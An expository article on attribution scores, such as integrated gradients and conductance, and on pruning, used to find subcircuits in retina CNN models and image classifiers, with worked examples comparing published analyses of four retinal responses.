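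They also removed filters in order of conductance until the classifier changed its answer, which took an average of 3.7 of the network's 5,484 filters. Removing very few filters can therefore change a response, but this experiment did not measure how many are needed to produce one.

### Shortening the list with symmetry

For a flash that fills the screen, Tanaka and colleagues reduced the retina model's 10,368 first-layer scores to eight without any approximation. All the units in a channel have the same activity, which can therefore come outside the sum:

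A_c = Σ (w_c·s) × G_cxy = (w_c·s) × Σ G_cxy

Here c is the channel, and the sum runs over all 36 × 36 positions (x, y). The sum of the effective weights at these positions acts as the effective weight of the channel. The weights can differ between positions, and a unit in the corner of the image may have almost no influence on the target.

For a vertical bar moving sideways, only units in the same column have identical activity, so the same step sums the effective weights within each column and leaves 288 scores.

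You can sum attributions within a channel for any stimulus, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues did so for natural films too. Keeping activity and effective weight as separate factors requires symmetry, because without it the pooled units have no single activity to multiply by the weight. Pooling over positions, like summing over time, can also hide an important channel, since contributions of +5 on one side and −5 on the other give a score of zero.

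For deeper networks and films without symmetry, Tanaka and colleagues sketch a method that works backwards from the output. It would summarise each channel's activity by at most K patterns, find the important channels in the last hidden layer, and then repeat the search in the layer below. The amount of computation would grow in proportion to the number of layers rather than exponentially.

### Conductance and the path through a hidden layer

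Dhamdhere and colleagues originally defined conductance with a separate term for each pixel's contribution through a hidden unit. The sum of these terms is the unit's total conductance. Mapping the individual terms shows which pixels mattered through that unit, which can help identify what the unit detects.

The detailed form was slow to compute. Shrikumar and colleagues showed that the total equals integrated gradients applied to the hidden layer, provided the layer follows the path that the changing stimulus produces. This gives the formula above, which doesn't require handling each pixel separately.

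The condition about the path is important because a different path can change the scores. In the three-unit example, a researcher could ignore the stimulus and move the hidden units in a straight line from their baseline activities, (0, 0, 0), to their final ones, (1, 0.5, 1). The target is then silent for the first 48 per cent of the path, and the attributions are 1.57, −0.52 and 0.05. They also add up to 1.1, but the inhibitory unit's score has shrunk by nearly half.

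The 2019 version of *How Important Is a Neuron?* gives a reason to reject the straight hidden path's scores. If a group of hidden units depends only on one group of inputs, the two groups should have the same total score. In the example, h₁ and h₃ depend only on x₁, which has an integrated gradients score of 2.1. The stimulus path gives the two units the same total (2.03 + 0.07), but the straight hidden path gives them a total of only 1.62.

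This problem does not arise in the first layer of the retina model, as long as the activity is measured before the threshold. That activity is a weighted sum of pixels, so when the stimulus follows a straight path, the units' activity does too. In later layers, a unit's activity may rise and then fall as the contrast increases, so the two calculations can give different results.

### Why a straight path

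The choice of path through stimulus space can also change the scores. In the three-unit network, suppose x₂ rises to 1 before x₁ does. Unit h₂ then rises only while the target is silent, so its score is zero. Units h₁ and h₃ score 1.06 and 0.04, and the sum is still 1.1. The scores no longer show the inhibition from h₂, even though the network and the stimulus are the same.

To choose between scoring methods, Sundararajan and colleagues listed axioms, or properties that any reasonable method should have. They used axioms because they couldn't tell from experiments whether a bad result came from the scoring method, the network's behavior, or the side effects of feeding the network altered images.

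| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If the stimulus and baseline differ in one input and the outputs differ, that input has a nonzero score |
| Implementation invariance | Networks that give the same output for every input give the same scores |
| Completeness | The scores add up to the difference between the two outputs |
| Dummy | An input that never affects the output has a score of zero |
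| Linearity | If a network is a weighted sum of two others, so are its scores |
| Symmetry preservation | Interchangeable inputs with equal baselines and equal final values have equal scores |

They argued that only path methods, which add up sensitivities along a path from the baseline to the stimulus, always satisfy implementation invariance, completeness, dummy and linearity. They also claimed that only the straight path preserves symmetry.

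Maheswaranathan and colleagues justify the straight path differently, as the only one that satisfies sensitivity and implementation invariance. This is wrong, since Sundararajan and colleagues note that every path method satisfies both. Implementation invariance is also an odd requirement for interneurons, because two networks can produce identical outputs with quite different hidden units, and we score those units to find out how one particular network works.

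The 2017 argument has gaps. Its claim about path methods came from the economics of cost-sharing, where people divide the cost of a joint project. There, extra demand never lowers the total cost, and nobody pays a negative share. But a neural network contains inhibition, so its output can fall when an input rises. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022), by Daniel Lundstrom and colleagues, showed with a counterexample that the theorem does not hold for neural networks.

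A scoring method can satisfy completeness, dummy and linearity and still give an input a negative score, even when raising that input never lowers the output. Suppose the output is x₁ × x₂ and both inputs rise from 0 to 1. If x₁ rises first, it gets a score of 0 and x₂ gets 1. If x₂ rises first, the scores are reversed. A method that doubles the scores from the first order and then subtracts the scores from the second order meets all three conditions, but it gives x₁ a score of 2 × 0 − 1 = −1.

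Lundstrom's group ruled out such methods with another axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which says that no score may be negative if the output never falls as the inputs move towards their final values. The remaining methods are all weighted averages over paths on which no input reverses direction. They include the Shapley value, which switches the inputs from baseline to final value one at a time and averages over all orders. Sundararajan and colleagues compare integrated gradients with the Shapley value on the smaller of two inputs, min(x₁, x₂), with final values of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while the Shapley value splits it equally. They concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

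The claim about symmetry also has a gap. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that the axiom applies only when two inputs start at the same value and end at the same value. They constructed a path that satisfies the axiom as written because it is straight in those cases, though it curves in others. They call this path artificial and see no reason to use it instead of the straight line. They also found that the exact sum requires the function to have a well-defined gradient almost everywhere along the path. Crossing a ReLU threshold at a single point doesn't affect the sum, but running along a threshold for part of the path can.

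*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) repairs the result by also requiring that scores not depend on the units of measurement. Among single paths on which no input reverses direction, the straight path is the only one that meets this requirement and preserves symmetry. The added requirement works because a change of units can make any two changing inputs start and end at the same values, and symmetry then forces the path to be straight. The paper also proves uniqueness from three other sets of axioms.

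These theorems strengthen the case for the straight path, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) objects that each one limits in advance which kind of method is allowed. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) proves that a few axioms determine the formula for a given path, so the choice of path remains open.

The straight path from a grey screen also has a practical advantage for the retina, because every point on it is the same film at lower contrast, which an experimenter could show to a real retina. The Shapley value would use films in which some pixels have their final values and others are still grey, and the network may never have received anything like them. But Tanaka and colleagues observe that different paths are suited to different questions, and that a film also has a natural path, the order in which the stimulus unfolded. If the same units rank highest along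 several reasonable paths, the choice of path matters little.

### Why an exact sum is not enough

In the three-unit network, the scores are a good guide to what can be removed. h₁ and h₂ have the largest scores in absolute size, and keeping only these units gives a response of 1.0, close to the original 1.1. Keeping h₁ alone still makes the target fire, but its response is 2.0, nearly twice the original. Choosing the two highest signed scores instead would keep h₁ and h₃ and give a response of 2.1.

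It is easy to build a network where this fails. Suppose a target with a bias of −1 receives 0.9 from unit A and 0.1 from each of ten other units, with all these inputs rising steadily from zero. The target's response is 0.9 + 1.0 − 1 = 0.9. Integrated gradients gives A a score of 0.43 and each of the others 0.05, which add up to 0.9 before rounding. A's score is nine times as large as any other, yet with A alone the target stays below its threshold and its response is zero.

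Shrikumar and colleagues write in their account of the method that the total score equals the effect of returning every unit in the layer to its baseline activity, but that this equality does not hold for a subset. The sum is exact because all the units change together. A's score reflects how sensitive the target was while the other ten units were helping to keep it active. Removing those units changes that sensitivity, so the original scores no longer apply.

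They measured the resulting error in a network that classifies handwritten digits. For each image, they reset the 10 per cent of units in a layer that had changed most from the baseline, then compared the change in the output with the sum of those units' scores. Integrated gradients was no more accurate than gradient times the change in activity. DeepLIFT is a faster method that compares the stimulus and baseline in one large step. Its error was 8 per cent smaller in the first layer and 43 per cent smaller in the second, even though it satisfies fewer axioms because it lacks implementation invariance.

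In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a more general limit on scores assigned to inputs. For reasonably flexible networks, any method that satisfies completeness and linearity can do no better than random guessing at some questions about how the network behaves. They recommend defining the question precisely and running the network repeatedly to answer it. For a subcircuit, that means removing the other units and measuring the neuron's response.

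Using effective weights in a reduced model can make this test seem unnecessary. Tanaka and colleagues connect the units they keep to the target with the effective weights from the full network. In the eleven-unit example, a reduced model built this way with only A would respond at 0.43, because A's effective weight still includes the influence of the ten discarded units. The original network with only A left would be silent. Maheswaranathan and colleagues went further for the burst after a missing flash by building a separate three-pathway model with its own threshold and checking that it reproduced the burst's main features.

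## Worked example: four responses of a retina model

Tanaka and colleagues used these scores in 2019 to explain four responses of the retina model. Maheswaranathan and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, analysed the same four responses in 2023. The two papers describe broadly similar circuits for the two responses to moving bars, but different circuits for the other two.

### The network and its accuracy

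In a real retina, signals pass through three strong thresholds on their way to the brain. Two are at the outputs of the bipolar cells, which carry signals inward from the light-sensitive cells, and the amacrine cells, most of which are inhibitory. The third is in the ganglion cells, which either fire or stay silent. Maheswaranathan and colleagues therefore expected their model to need about three layers, each with a filter and a threshold, and adding more layers did not improve the predictions. Eight channels per hidden layer was the smallest number that came close to the best accuracy.

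The first layer's eight filters cover the last 400 milliseconds of film, and the later layers combine only the first-layer units' current outputs. Every effect of timing in the four responses therefore starts in those eight filters. Fitting them directly would mean learning 8 × 15 × 15 × 40 = 72,000 weights. The group instead trained stacks of 3-by-3 filters, with 6,336 weights, and then merged them into the large filters. This method gave better predictions.

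The recordings came from 26 ganglion cells in three salamander retinas. All but one were OFF cells, which respond mainly to dimming, and 17 were fast OFF cells, which also respond to brightening. The group had recorded a few more ON cells, which respond to brightening, but excluded them because their responses varied too much between repeats. The four explanations therefore come from a model of mostly OFF cells.

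For each retina, the group trained one network on responses to natural images and another on responses to white noise, a flickering checkerboard of random black and white squares. They tested the networks on a minute of new film that they had shown to the retina five to ten times. The networks predicted the responses much better than either the linear-nonlinear model or the generalized linear model, which adds feedback from the cell's own recent spikes. Their accuracy was close to the limit set by the cells' variability, but that limit would rise with more repeats.

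The networks trained on natural images then received the stimuli from eight classic experiments, none of which appeared in the training film. They reproduced seven of the eight effects, including the four below.

### The omitted stimulus response

The omitted stimulus response is a large burst of firing after a flash is missing from a regular series. The flashes before it cause only small responses. At 6 to 12 flashes per second, the burst peaks at a roughly constant delay after the missing flash was due, so the time from the last flash to the peak grows with the interval between flashes. An explanation has to account for both the burst and its timing.

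Earlier models did not fully explain the timing. One model gave bipolar cells an internal oscillation that adjusted to the flash rate, but recordings from bipolar cells showed no such adjustment. Another combined an ON pathway with an OFF pathway and produced a burst, but at slower flash rates only the start of the burst shifted, not its peak.

Tanaka and colleagues scored the eight first-layer channels in every time bin for a stimulus of three flashes followed by a gap. Channel 3 accounted for most of the small responses to the flashes, and channels 2 and 6 for most of the burst. These three channels make up the subcircuit. The researchers labeled each of them ON or OFF by combining its filter with its effective weight. A channel is ON if brightening the screen raises the target's response through that channel. Channel 3 was OFF, and channels 2 and 6 were ON.

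The choice of three channels was partly a matter of judgement. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Tanaka and colleagues wrote that the number seemed arbitrary and that channel 1 also looked important in the plots. The paper's standard of success, a large burst whose peak depends on the flash rate, does not set a cut-off for the scores.

The timing comes from a difference between the filters of the two ON channels. Channel 2's filter peaks at a short delay and then has a long tail, so its activity depends on the last flash and, more weakly, on the flashes before it. The effects of these flashes add up, and the earlier ones have more effect when the flashes are closer together. Channel 6's filter peaks later and then drops quickly. By the time of the burst, only the last flash affects this channel, so the channel contributes about the same amount at every flash rate.

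As a made-up example of how the peak moves, suppose channel 2 contributes 3, 1 and 0 at three successive moments after a single flash, and channel 6 contributes 0, 3 and 2. Earlier flashes double channel 2's contribution in a fast series but don't change it in a slow one.

| | Moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast series: channel 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Fast series: channel 6 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
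| **Fast series: total** | **6** | **5** | **2** |
| Slow series: channel 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Slow series: channel 6 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| **Slow series: total** | **3** | **4** | **2** |

The burst peaks at moment 1 after the fast series and at moment 2 after the slow one. The interval between flashes changes the balance between an early contribution and a late one, and the peak moves with that balance, though nothing in the circuit measures the interval. The peak can't move earlier than the early contribution's peak or later than the late one's, so such a mechanism should work only over a limited range of flash rates. The filters' 400-millisecond window also limits the mechanism, because it holds four or five flashes at 12 per second but only two or three at 6 per second.

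Maheswaranathan and colleagues also ended with three channels, but they describe two as OFF and one as biphasic ON. A biphasic filter has a positive phase and a negative phase, so the channel responds in opposite ways to recent light and to slightly earlier light. The biphasic channel and one of the OFF channels produced the burst, and the ratio of their contributions determined when the burst peaked. OFF channels produced the small responses to the regular flashes. A network trained on white noise had no biphasic ON channel and no omitted stimulus response. This is consistent with the burst depending on that channel, but the two networks also differed in other ways.

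### Testing the three pathways

The two papers used their three channels differently. In 2019, Tanaka and colleagues connected theirs to the target with effective weights from the full network. These weights change from moment to moment and from one stimulus to the next, so computing the reduced model's response to a new flash rate requires running the full network first. A match between the reduced model and the full one shows only that the scores of the other five channels add up to very little.

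The separate model that Maheswaranathan and colleagues built can run by itself. Each of its three pathways has a filter and a threshold. The model sums their outputs and applies one more threshold, with no second hidden layer in between. The model produced the burst, and the peak moved with the flash interval much as in the full network. This result is much better evidence that three pathways of this kind are sufficient.

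It is still a new model, though, not the trained network with five channels removed. That network might respond differently, because its second layer combines all eight channels before the signal reaches the target. Neither paper reports testing this removal. The 2023 paper also reports a separate model for the omitted stimulus response alone, so only the scores support the circuits for the other three responses.

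A later experiment raises doubts about the timing mechanism in real retinas. In *Temporal pattern recognition in retinal ganglion cells*, Ebert, Buffet and colleagues (2024) recorded from mouse ON ganglion cells during series of 12 dark flashes. They then applied strychnine, which blocks the signals of one class of inhibitory amacrine cells. The burst remained, but its timing no longer followed the flash rate. Lengthening the interval between flashes by 10 milliseconds delayed the peak by about 11 milliseconds before the drug, but by less than 1 millisecond with it.

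Ebert and colleagues conclude that the 2019 explanation, in which two excitatory ON pathways set the timing, does not fit their results. They propose that an inhibitory connection delays the burst and weakens with repeated use. Rapid flashes weaken it more, so the burst comes earlier. The retina model cannot work this way because none of its weights change during a stimulus.

The scores can still be correct as a description of the model. A first-layer channel's score covers every route from that channel to the target, including routes through second-layer units that inhibit it. Mice and salamanders may also use different mechanisms. Ebert and colleagues suggest that the channels in the model combine properties of bipolar and amacrine cells. Nobody has yet identified the particular amacrine cells involved, according to the review *The mysterious middlemen making your vision pop*.

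### Latency coding

Many ganglion cells fire a burst when brightness changes suddenly, as it often does when the eye moves. The burst comes sooner when the change is larger, so its delay carries information about the size of the change.

For a sudden dimming of the whole screen, Tanaka and colleagues reduced the eight channels to two, a fast OFF channel and a slow ON channel. The OFF channel excites the target first, and the ON channel's negative contribution follows. A deeper dimming strengthens this delayed inhibition, which cuts off the later part of the burst and makes the firing peak earlier.

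This works only if the inhibition grows faster than the excitation. Suppose a slight dimming produces excitation of 2, 4, 5 and 3 over four time steps and inhibition of 0, 0, 0 and 1. The response is 2, 4, 5, 2, which peaks at the third step. If a deeper dimming doubled both, the response would double too and still peak at the third step. But if the excitation doubles to 4, 8, 10 and 6 while the inhibition rises to 0, 1, 5 and 6, the response is 4, 7, 5, 0, and the peak moves to the second step.

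"Inhibition" here means only a negative contribution. Dimming makes an ON channel less active, so the slow ON channel may just be exciting the target less.

Tanaka and colleagues noted that other researchers had already proposed this pair of pathways to explain latency coding. They also cited drug experiments as evidence that the response needs both ON and OFF bipolar cells.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues separated the positive contributions from the negative and checked whether each came from an ON or OFF channel. They found stronger inhibition in both pathways when the burst came early. Excitation and inhibition both started sooner after a strong dimming. They propose that, in addition to the difference between the pathways, timing differences between excitation and inhibition within each pathway help produce latency coding.

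They also read the drug experiments differently. When the drugs blocked the ON pathway, the OFF pathway still showed latency coding, which a circuit that depends on both pathways cannot explain. Other recordings had shown that salamander ON-OFF ganglion cells receive excitation and inhibition from both pathways. The 2023 explanation fits this evidence better, but it requires a larger subcircuit than one ON channel and one OFF channel.

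### Motion reversal

When a moving bar suddenly turns back, ganglion cells near the turning point fire a sharp burst together. The burst comes at a fixed delay after the reversal, not when the bar re-enters each cell's receptive field, the patch of the visual field to which the cell responds. This holds as long as the bar turns within about 110 micrometres of the centre of the receptive field. A linear-nonlinear model reproduces only the ordinary response to the bar's first arrival.

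Tanaka and colleagues computed 288 scores for the bar, and only channels 2 and 3 had large ones. Channel 3 produced the burst, but its activity alone doesn't explain how. During the burst, its units were above their resting level at some positions and below it at others. With fixed weights, their contributions would largely cancel, but the units' effective weights rapidly changed sign, so the contributions added up.

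For example, suppose the activity is +2 at one position and −2 at another. If both have a weight of +1, the weighted sum is 0. If the effective weight of the unit with activity −2 flips to −1, the sum becomes 2 + 2 = 4, and the target fires.

The flip depends on thresholds later in the network. The reduced model includes their effect in its effective weights, so it can show that the weights change sign at the right time, but not which second-layer units cause the change.

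Channel 2 explains the fixed delay. With channel 3 alone, a reversal further from the centre of the receptive field would produce a later and longer response. But channel 2's inhibition also increases with distance from the centre and cuts off the late part of the response, so the peaks for near and far reversals come at about the same time.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues reached much the same explanation by looking at total excitation and total inhibition. For distant reversals, excitation was stronger and lasted longer, and the delayed inhibition was also stronger. They mapped the contributions by position and found that the burst came mainly from units near the centre of the target's receptive field, where the net contribution switched between inhibition and excitation over time. Both papers note the similarity to an existing experiment-based model that combines ON and OFF bipolar cells.

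### Motion anticipation

When a bar moves across the retina, the peak of activity across the ganglion cells is shifted forward in the direction of motion. This shift compensates for the time the retina takes to process light, which would otherwise make the activity trail behind the bar.

Part of the explanation is that receptive fields are wide, so a bar reaches the edge of a cell's receptive field before the centre, and cells ahead of the bar are already responding. Inhibition then has to reduce the activity of the cells behind the bar. In the 2019 analysis by Tanaka and colleagues, channel 3 provides the excitation and channel 2 provides inhibition that is slightly stronger on the trailing side. When the bar moves the other way, the stronger inhibition switches sides.

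For example, five cells might lie in a row from behind the bar to ahead of it, with the third at the bar's position. If their excitation is 2, 4, 5, 4 and 2, and their inhibition is 2, 3, 3, 1 and 0, subtracting the inhibition gives responses of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 2. The excitation is centred on the bar, but the response peaks one cell ahead of it.

In existing theories, this inhibition arrives late, after the bar has passed. Maheswaranathan and colleagues agree that inhibition shifts the peak, but in their network excitation and inhibition largely overlapped in time. The peak shifted because the two had different shapes, each stronger at different points of the travelling wave. A physiologist who blocked only the late inhibition might therefore see a smaller effect than the existing theories predict.

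### Why the two analyses differ

Neither paper explains why the subcircuits changed. Maheswaranathan and colleagues cite the 2019 paper as the source of their method, but do not compare their circuits with the earlier ones. For latency coding, they argue against the older two-pathway theory without mentioning that the 2019 analysis had supported it. A conference poster by Tanaka and colleagues had marked latency coding as "verified", along with the two motion responses, because the circuit matched existing theory and experiments. The revision four years later shows that such a match is much weaker evidence than a direct test.

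The two circuits for the omitted stimulus response are more alike than their descriptions make them seem. If we match their channels by function, only one clear difference remains.

| Role in the response | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Small responses to the regular flashes | OFF | OFF |
| Part of the burst that grows at higher flash rates | ON | OFF |
| The other main part of the burst | ON | Biphasic ON |

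The papers could disagree because they define ON and OFF differently. The 2019 paper labels a channel by its filter and effective weight together. For latency coding, the 2023 paper labels a channel by its own response to a flash, regardless of its effect on the target. An OFF channel with a negative effective weight would be ON by the 2019 rule and OFF by the 2023 rule. If the 2023 paper also used its latency coding rule for the omitted stimulus response, the two papers may be describing similar channels under different names.

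The networks may also differ. Channel numbers apply only within one trained network, so "channel 2" in one paper need not correspond to channel 2 in the other. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that networks trained on the same retina from different random starting weights developed very similar channels, while networks fitted to different retinas differed more. Any difference between the two papers' networks is therefore more likely to come from the choice of retina than from the random starting weights.

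In 2019, Tanaka and colleagues suggested that networks with different starting weights, architectures and recordings might all reduce to the same small circuit for a given response, but they left the test for later work. The two published circuits divide the computation in the same way, but it isn't clear that they share the same parts, and two cases are too few to settle the question. The 2023 group has released its code and data, so someone could apply the same rule for labelling and selecting channels to all the networks.

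The 2019 analysis used only three channels for all four responses, and most of the contribution came from channels 2 and 3. The NeurIPS reviewer asked whether a network with only two or three channels would have been enough. Such a network probably would not have predicted responses to natural scenes as well, because accuracy kept improving up to about eight channels. The other channels presumably matter for responses that these four stimuli do not produce.

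### Natural scenes and white noise

Scores can also show whether the network processes two kinds of stimulus in the same way. Maheswaranathan and colleagues averaged each first-layer channel's contributions over positions, which gave eight numbers for each moment of a response. They then used a clustering algorithm to sort these moments into four groups by the similarity of their numbers. Different bursts in response to natural scenes fell into several of the groups, while most responses to white noise fell into one.

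They also drew a map that places similar lists close together, and added the responses to the laboratory stimuli. The region for natural scenes contained the region for white noise and extended well beyond it. The omitted stimulus response, latency coding and contrast adaptation (in which cells become less sensitive when the overall contrast is high) lay outside the white-noise region. The two motion responses lay partly outside it. Frequency doubling, in which a cell responds twice per cycle to a pattern of stripes that keeps reversing, lay inside.

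The map alone would be weak evidence. t-SNE, the method used to make it, preserves which points are neighbours but can distort distances and areas, and each laboratory stimulus supplied only one to four conditions. The researchers also chose the number of groups. But the networks trained on white noise provide a separate check. They mostly failed to reproduce contrast adaptation, latency coding and the omitted stimulus response, reproduced the motion responses less strongly, and reproduced frequency doubling as well as the other networks did. This is close to the order that the map suggests.

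White noise has long been a standard stimulus for measuring visual neurons, partly because it contains no patterns. A retina model trained on it would predict responses to white noise reasonably well but would not contain a circuit for the omitted stimulus response, so a researcher using that model might never find the circuit.

Natural images also had a gap. Some ganglion cells respond when an object moves differently from its background, but much less when the whole scene moves, as it does when the eye moves. To test for this, the group showed the network a jittering patch of stripes surrounded by more stripes, which jittered either in step with the patch or independently. They divided the response to shared motion by the response to independent motion, so a ratio well below one indicates sensitivity to moving objects.

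The original networks failed this test because nothing in their training film moved against its background. In networks trained on films of swimming fish, the ratio fell to the range found in real cells. The original networks' failure was not obvious in advance. Their film of jittering photographs also had no moving bars or regular flashes, yet they still reproduced motion reversal, motion anticipation and the omitted stimulus response.

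### From single responses to recurring patterns

Sorting each moment into one of four groups is crude if several patterns can occur at once. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) allows patterns to combine. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a collection of recurring patterns, called modes, and describes each list of contributions as a sum of a few of them.

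They applied this to the same kind of retina model, but usually explained how unusual the combined response of all the model neurons was, rather than one neuron's firing rate. A positive contribution then moves the whole population further from its average response. With this target, they could study many cells at once, but a mode found this way does not directly explain why a particular cell fired.

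Different modes drove the same cell at different times. Melander and colleagues grouped the cells by the modes that accompanied their firing and found three groups. They found nearly the same groups whether they used contributions from the first hidden layer or the second. The earlier analyses had concentrated on the first layer, and this result is evidence that the groups do not depend on that choice.

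They also examined which pattern of light each cell was most sensitive to at a given moment. A single mode tended to produce similar patterns in different cells. When several modes were active together, the pattern depended on the combination, and ranged from the familiar bright centre with a dark surround, or the reverse, to stripes and textures. A cell's changing sensitivity may therefore come from different combinations of a few channel groups. If so, researchers might be able to assemble the subcircuits for many responses from the same few modes rather than search for each one separately.

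In its present form, the method is less suitable for the four responses. Melander and colleagues built their modes from positive contributions only, but latency coding and both motion responses depend on inhibition that arrives at the right time or place. They tested the effect of removing channels in a mode in ResNet-50, an image classifier, but not in the retina model. Removing 2 per cent of ResNet-50's channels, chosen from the modes most closely linked to black widow spiders, greatly reduced recognition of the spiders and had little effect on other categories.

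*Adaptation of retinal discriminability to natural scenes* adds random variation to the three-layer retina model to study how well the retina's output distinguishes similar images. *Classification and analysis of retinal interneurons by computational structure under natural scenes* fits a related two-layer network directly to recordings from amacrine cells in mice. The target unit in such a model would represent an interneuron, and a researcher could look for the subcircuit behind the inhibition itself.

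## Cutting the network down by pruning

The retina studies scored channels while the whole network was running, and neither reported switching off the low-scoring ones. Removing them is the main step in pruning, which engineers developed to make networks smaller and faster. In 2022, Hamblin and colleagues adapted pruning to explain individual channels in image classifiers.

They start with a target response f, a set of images x₁ … xₙ and a network with weights θ. The task is to find pruned weights θ̄ that minimise

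Σᵢ |f(θ; xᵢ) − f(θ̄; xᵢ)|

while keeping at most κ weights. Each kept weight has its original value, and all the others become zero. In their experiments the parts were whole kernels, so κ limited the number of kernels.

Testing every subset of kernels is impossible. There are about 4 × 10⁴³ ways to keep 13 kernels out of 12,864, and a computer that tested a billion of them every second would need more than 10²⁷ years. The usual shortcut is to score each kernel by estimating how much the response would change without it, then keep the κ kernels with the highest scores. Ranking is easy, but it assumes that the effect of removing several kernels is the sum of their individual effects. Thresholds in the network can make this assumption false.

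### Three pruning scores

A kernel produces an output, a, at each position of a map with H rows and W columns. The ActGrad score multiplies each output by the target's sensitivity to it, which estimates how much the response would change if that output became zero:

ActGrad = (1/HW) Σ |a × ∂f/∂a|

SNIP makes the same kind of estimate for each weight, w, in a kernel of K by K weights:

SNIP = (1/K²) Σ |w × ∂f/∂w|

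Both are forms of gradient times activation, so both can miss a part whose effect has levelled off at the actual stimulus. They use absolute values, so a strongly inhibitory kernel ranks as high as a strongly excitatory one, and the score doesn't show which kind it is. Hamblin and colleagues score a kernel on several images by adding up its scores for each image.

The two scores are identical for a single weight used at a single position. They can differ for larger kernels because ActGrad cancels opposite effects of different weights at the same position before taking the absolute value, while SNIP cancels opposite effects of the same weight at different positions.

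Both scores measure a kernel's importance in the full network, but that importance can change once other kernels are removed. FORCE therefore removes kernels over several rounds, computing SNIP scores on the remaining network before each one. Hamblin and colleagues used ten rounds, each keeping the same proportion of the remaining kernels. Going from 12,864 kernels to 13 means keeping about half in each round.

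A made-up example shows why rescoring might help. Suppose signals reach the target by eleven routes. One runs through unit R and contributes 0.5. The other ten share a connection into unit P, then fan out and contribute 0.1 each. The connection into P scores 1.0 because it carries all ten routes, but each connection after P scores only 0.1. The two connections through R score 0.5 each. Keeping only the three highest-scoring connections leaves the one into P and the two through R. The connection into P then has no path to the target, so rescoring would give it zero.

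Hamblin and colleagues call such parts dead ends. Deleting them makes the circuit smaller without changing the response. A channel that has lost all its incoming kernels still outputs a constant because of its bias. When drawing circuit diagrams, the group removed these channels too. This changed the response only in circuits with fewer than a tenth of their kernels left. The change was usually small, and sometimes it improved the match to the original response.

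The researcher scores and ranks the kernels, sets the lowest-ranked ones to zero, and runs the images again to measure how much the response has changed. Repeating the last two steps with different numbers of kernels gives a curve of faithfulness against circuit size. The researcher then picks the smallest circuit that meets the chosen standard of success.

### How much could be removed

Hamblin and colleagues ran their 2022 tests on AlexNet, VGG11, Inception and ResNet18, all trained to classify photographs, and on a second version of AlexNet whose training favoured using fewer kernels. In each network, they pruned circuits for 60 channels (which they call filters), all from the third convolutional layer or later so that every circuit would span several layers. They scored the kernels on 2,000 images, two from each of 1,000 categories, then built circuits of 13 sizes, from 99 per cent of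 the kernels down to 0.1 per cent. These percentages count only kernels with a path to the target channel.

The three scores worked about equally well, with ActGrad slightly ahead at some sizes. All three did better than ranking kernels by the average size of their weights, because a kernel can have large weights and still matter mainly to other channels. The extra rounds of FORCE brought no clear benefit. The group mentions that this may be because each round is meant to preserve the response of the previous pruned network rather than the original, so errors can build up.

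Some channels needed far fewer kernels than others to preserve their responses. The group pruned circuits for all 896 channels in the last three convolutional layers of the AlexNet trained to use fewer kernels. With half the kernels left, every circuit's responses had a correlation above 0.99 with the original ones. With 20 per cent or less, the correlations varied widely, and a few channels kept their responses even at 0.1 per cent. But 81 per cent of the circuits cut to 0.1 per cent no longer had any path from the image to the target, compared with 6 per cent of those cut to 1 per cent.

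The circuit of 13 kernels, found for channel 56 in the third layer of the standard AlexNet, is therefore an unusually good result. The thickest connections in the pruned diagram suggest that the channel mostly detects a magenta dot to the right of the centre of its patch, although an artificial image that strongly excites the channel suggests that it detects something complicated. Anyone could test the magenta-dot explanation by showing the network magenta dots in different places.

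Small changes to the scoring can produce a different circuit. Scores may be higher in one layer than in another, so Hamblin and colleagues tried rescaling them within each layer. When they pruned the circuits for 20 channels to a tenth of their kernels, pruning by the original scores kept almost all the first-layer kernels, while pruning by the rescaled scores kept only 35 to 60 per cent. Rescaling made some circuits more faithful and others less so.

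### Does one unit do one job?

When a unit responds to two kinds of image that seem unrelated, the images may share a feature that people overlook, or the unit may combine two separate detectors. Pruning can help distinguish these cases. If the images share a feature, a subcircuit extracted for one kind should also respond to the other.

To find suitable channels, Hamblin and colleagues collected the 300 image patches that excited each channel most and looked at how the whole layer responded to them. If these responses formed separate clusters, the patches probably showed different things. Channel 9 in the fifth layer of the modified AlexNet responded to both terrier faces and metal cylinders with horizontal lines.

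The group extracted a subcircuit for each kind of image at 70 sizes, from 50 per cent of the kernels down to 0.5 per cent. As the subcircuits shrank, each stopped responding to the other kind of image well before it stopped responding to its own. The two subcircuits used much the same kernels in the first layer but different ones in later layers.

Any two sets of images might give somewhat different subcircuits, so the group also divided the terriers and cylinders at random into two mixed sets. The subcircuits for these sets shared most of their kernels, and each preserved the responses to the other set. This shows that the original separation came from the difference between terriers and cylinders, not from splitting the images. A channel that responds to monkey faces and written text also separated into two subcircuits.

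These results are good evidence that one channel can contain two mechanisms, but weaker evidence that it represents two concepts, because the same method also divides AlexNet's circle detector, which most people would say represents one concept. That channel uses almost entirely different kernels for arcs at different rotations, and a subcircuit extracted for one rotation did not respond to arcs at the others.

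The channel's inhibition by right-angled corners also has several parts. Subcircuits for corners at two different orientations shared less than a tenth of their kernels, though each also worked for corners turned by 90 degrees. Hamblin and colleagues suggest that each subcircuit handles the turned corners because turning a corner by 90 degrees has the same effect as sliding one of its edges, and a convolutional layer detects a line at any position. They had predicted the inhibition, which would make the channel respond to circles but not squares.

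Pruning can therefore show that different images activate a unit through different connections. The unit counts as having one function if a person sees the images as one kind of thing, and two otherwise. A neuroscientist could run the same test, including the random split, on a model neuron that responds to both a missing flash and a reversing bar.

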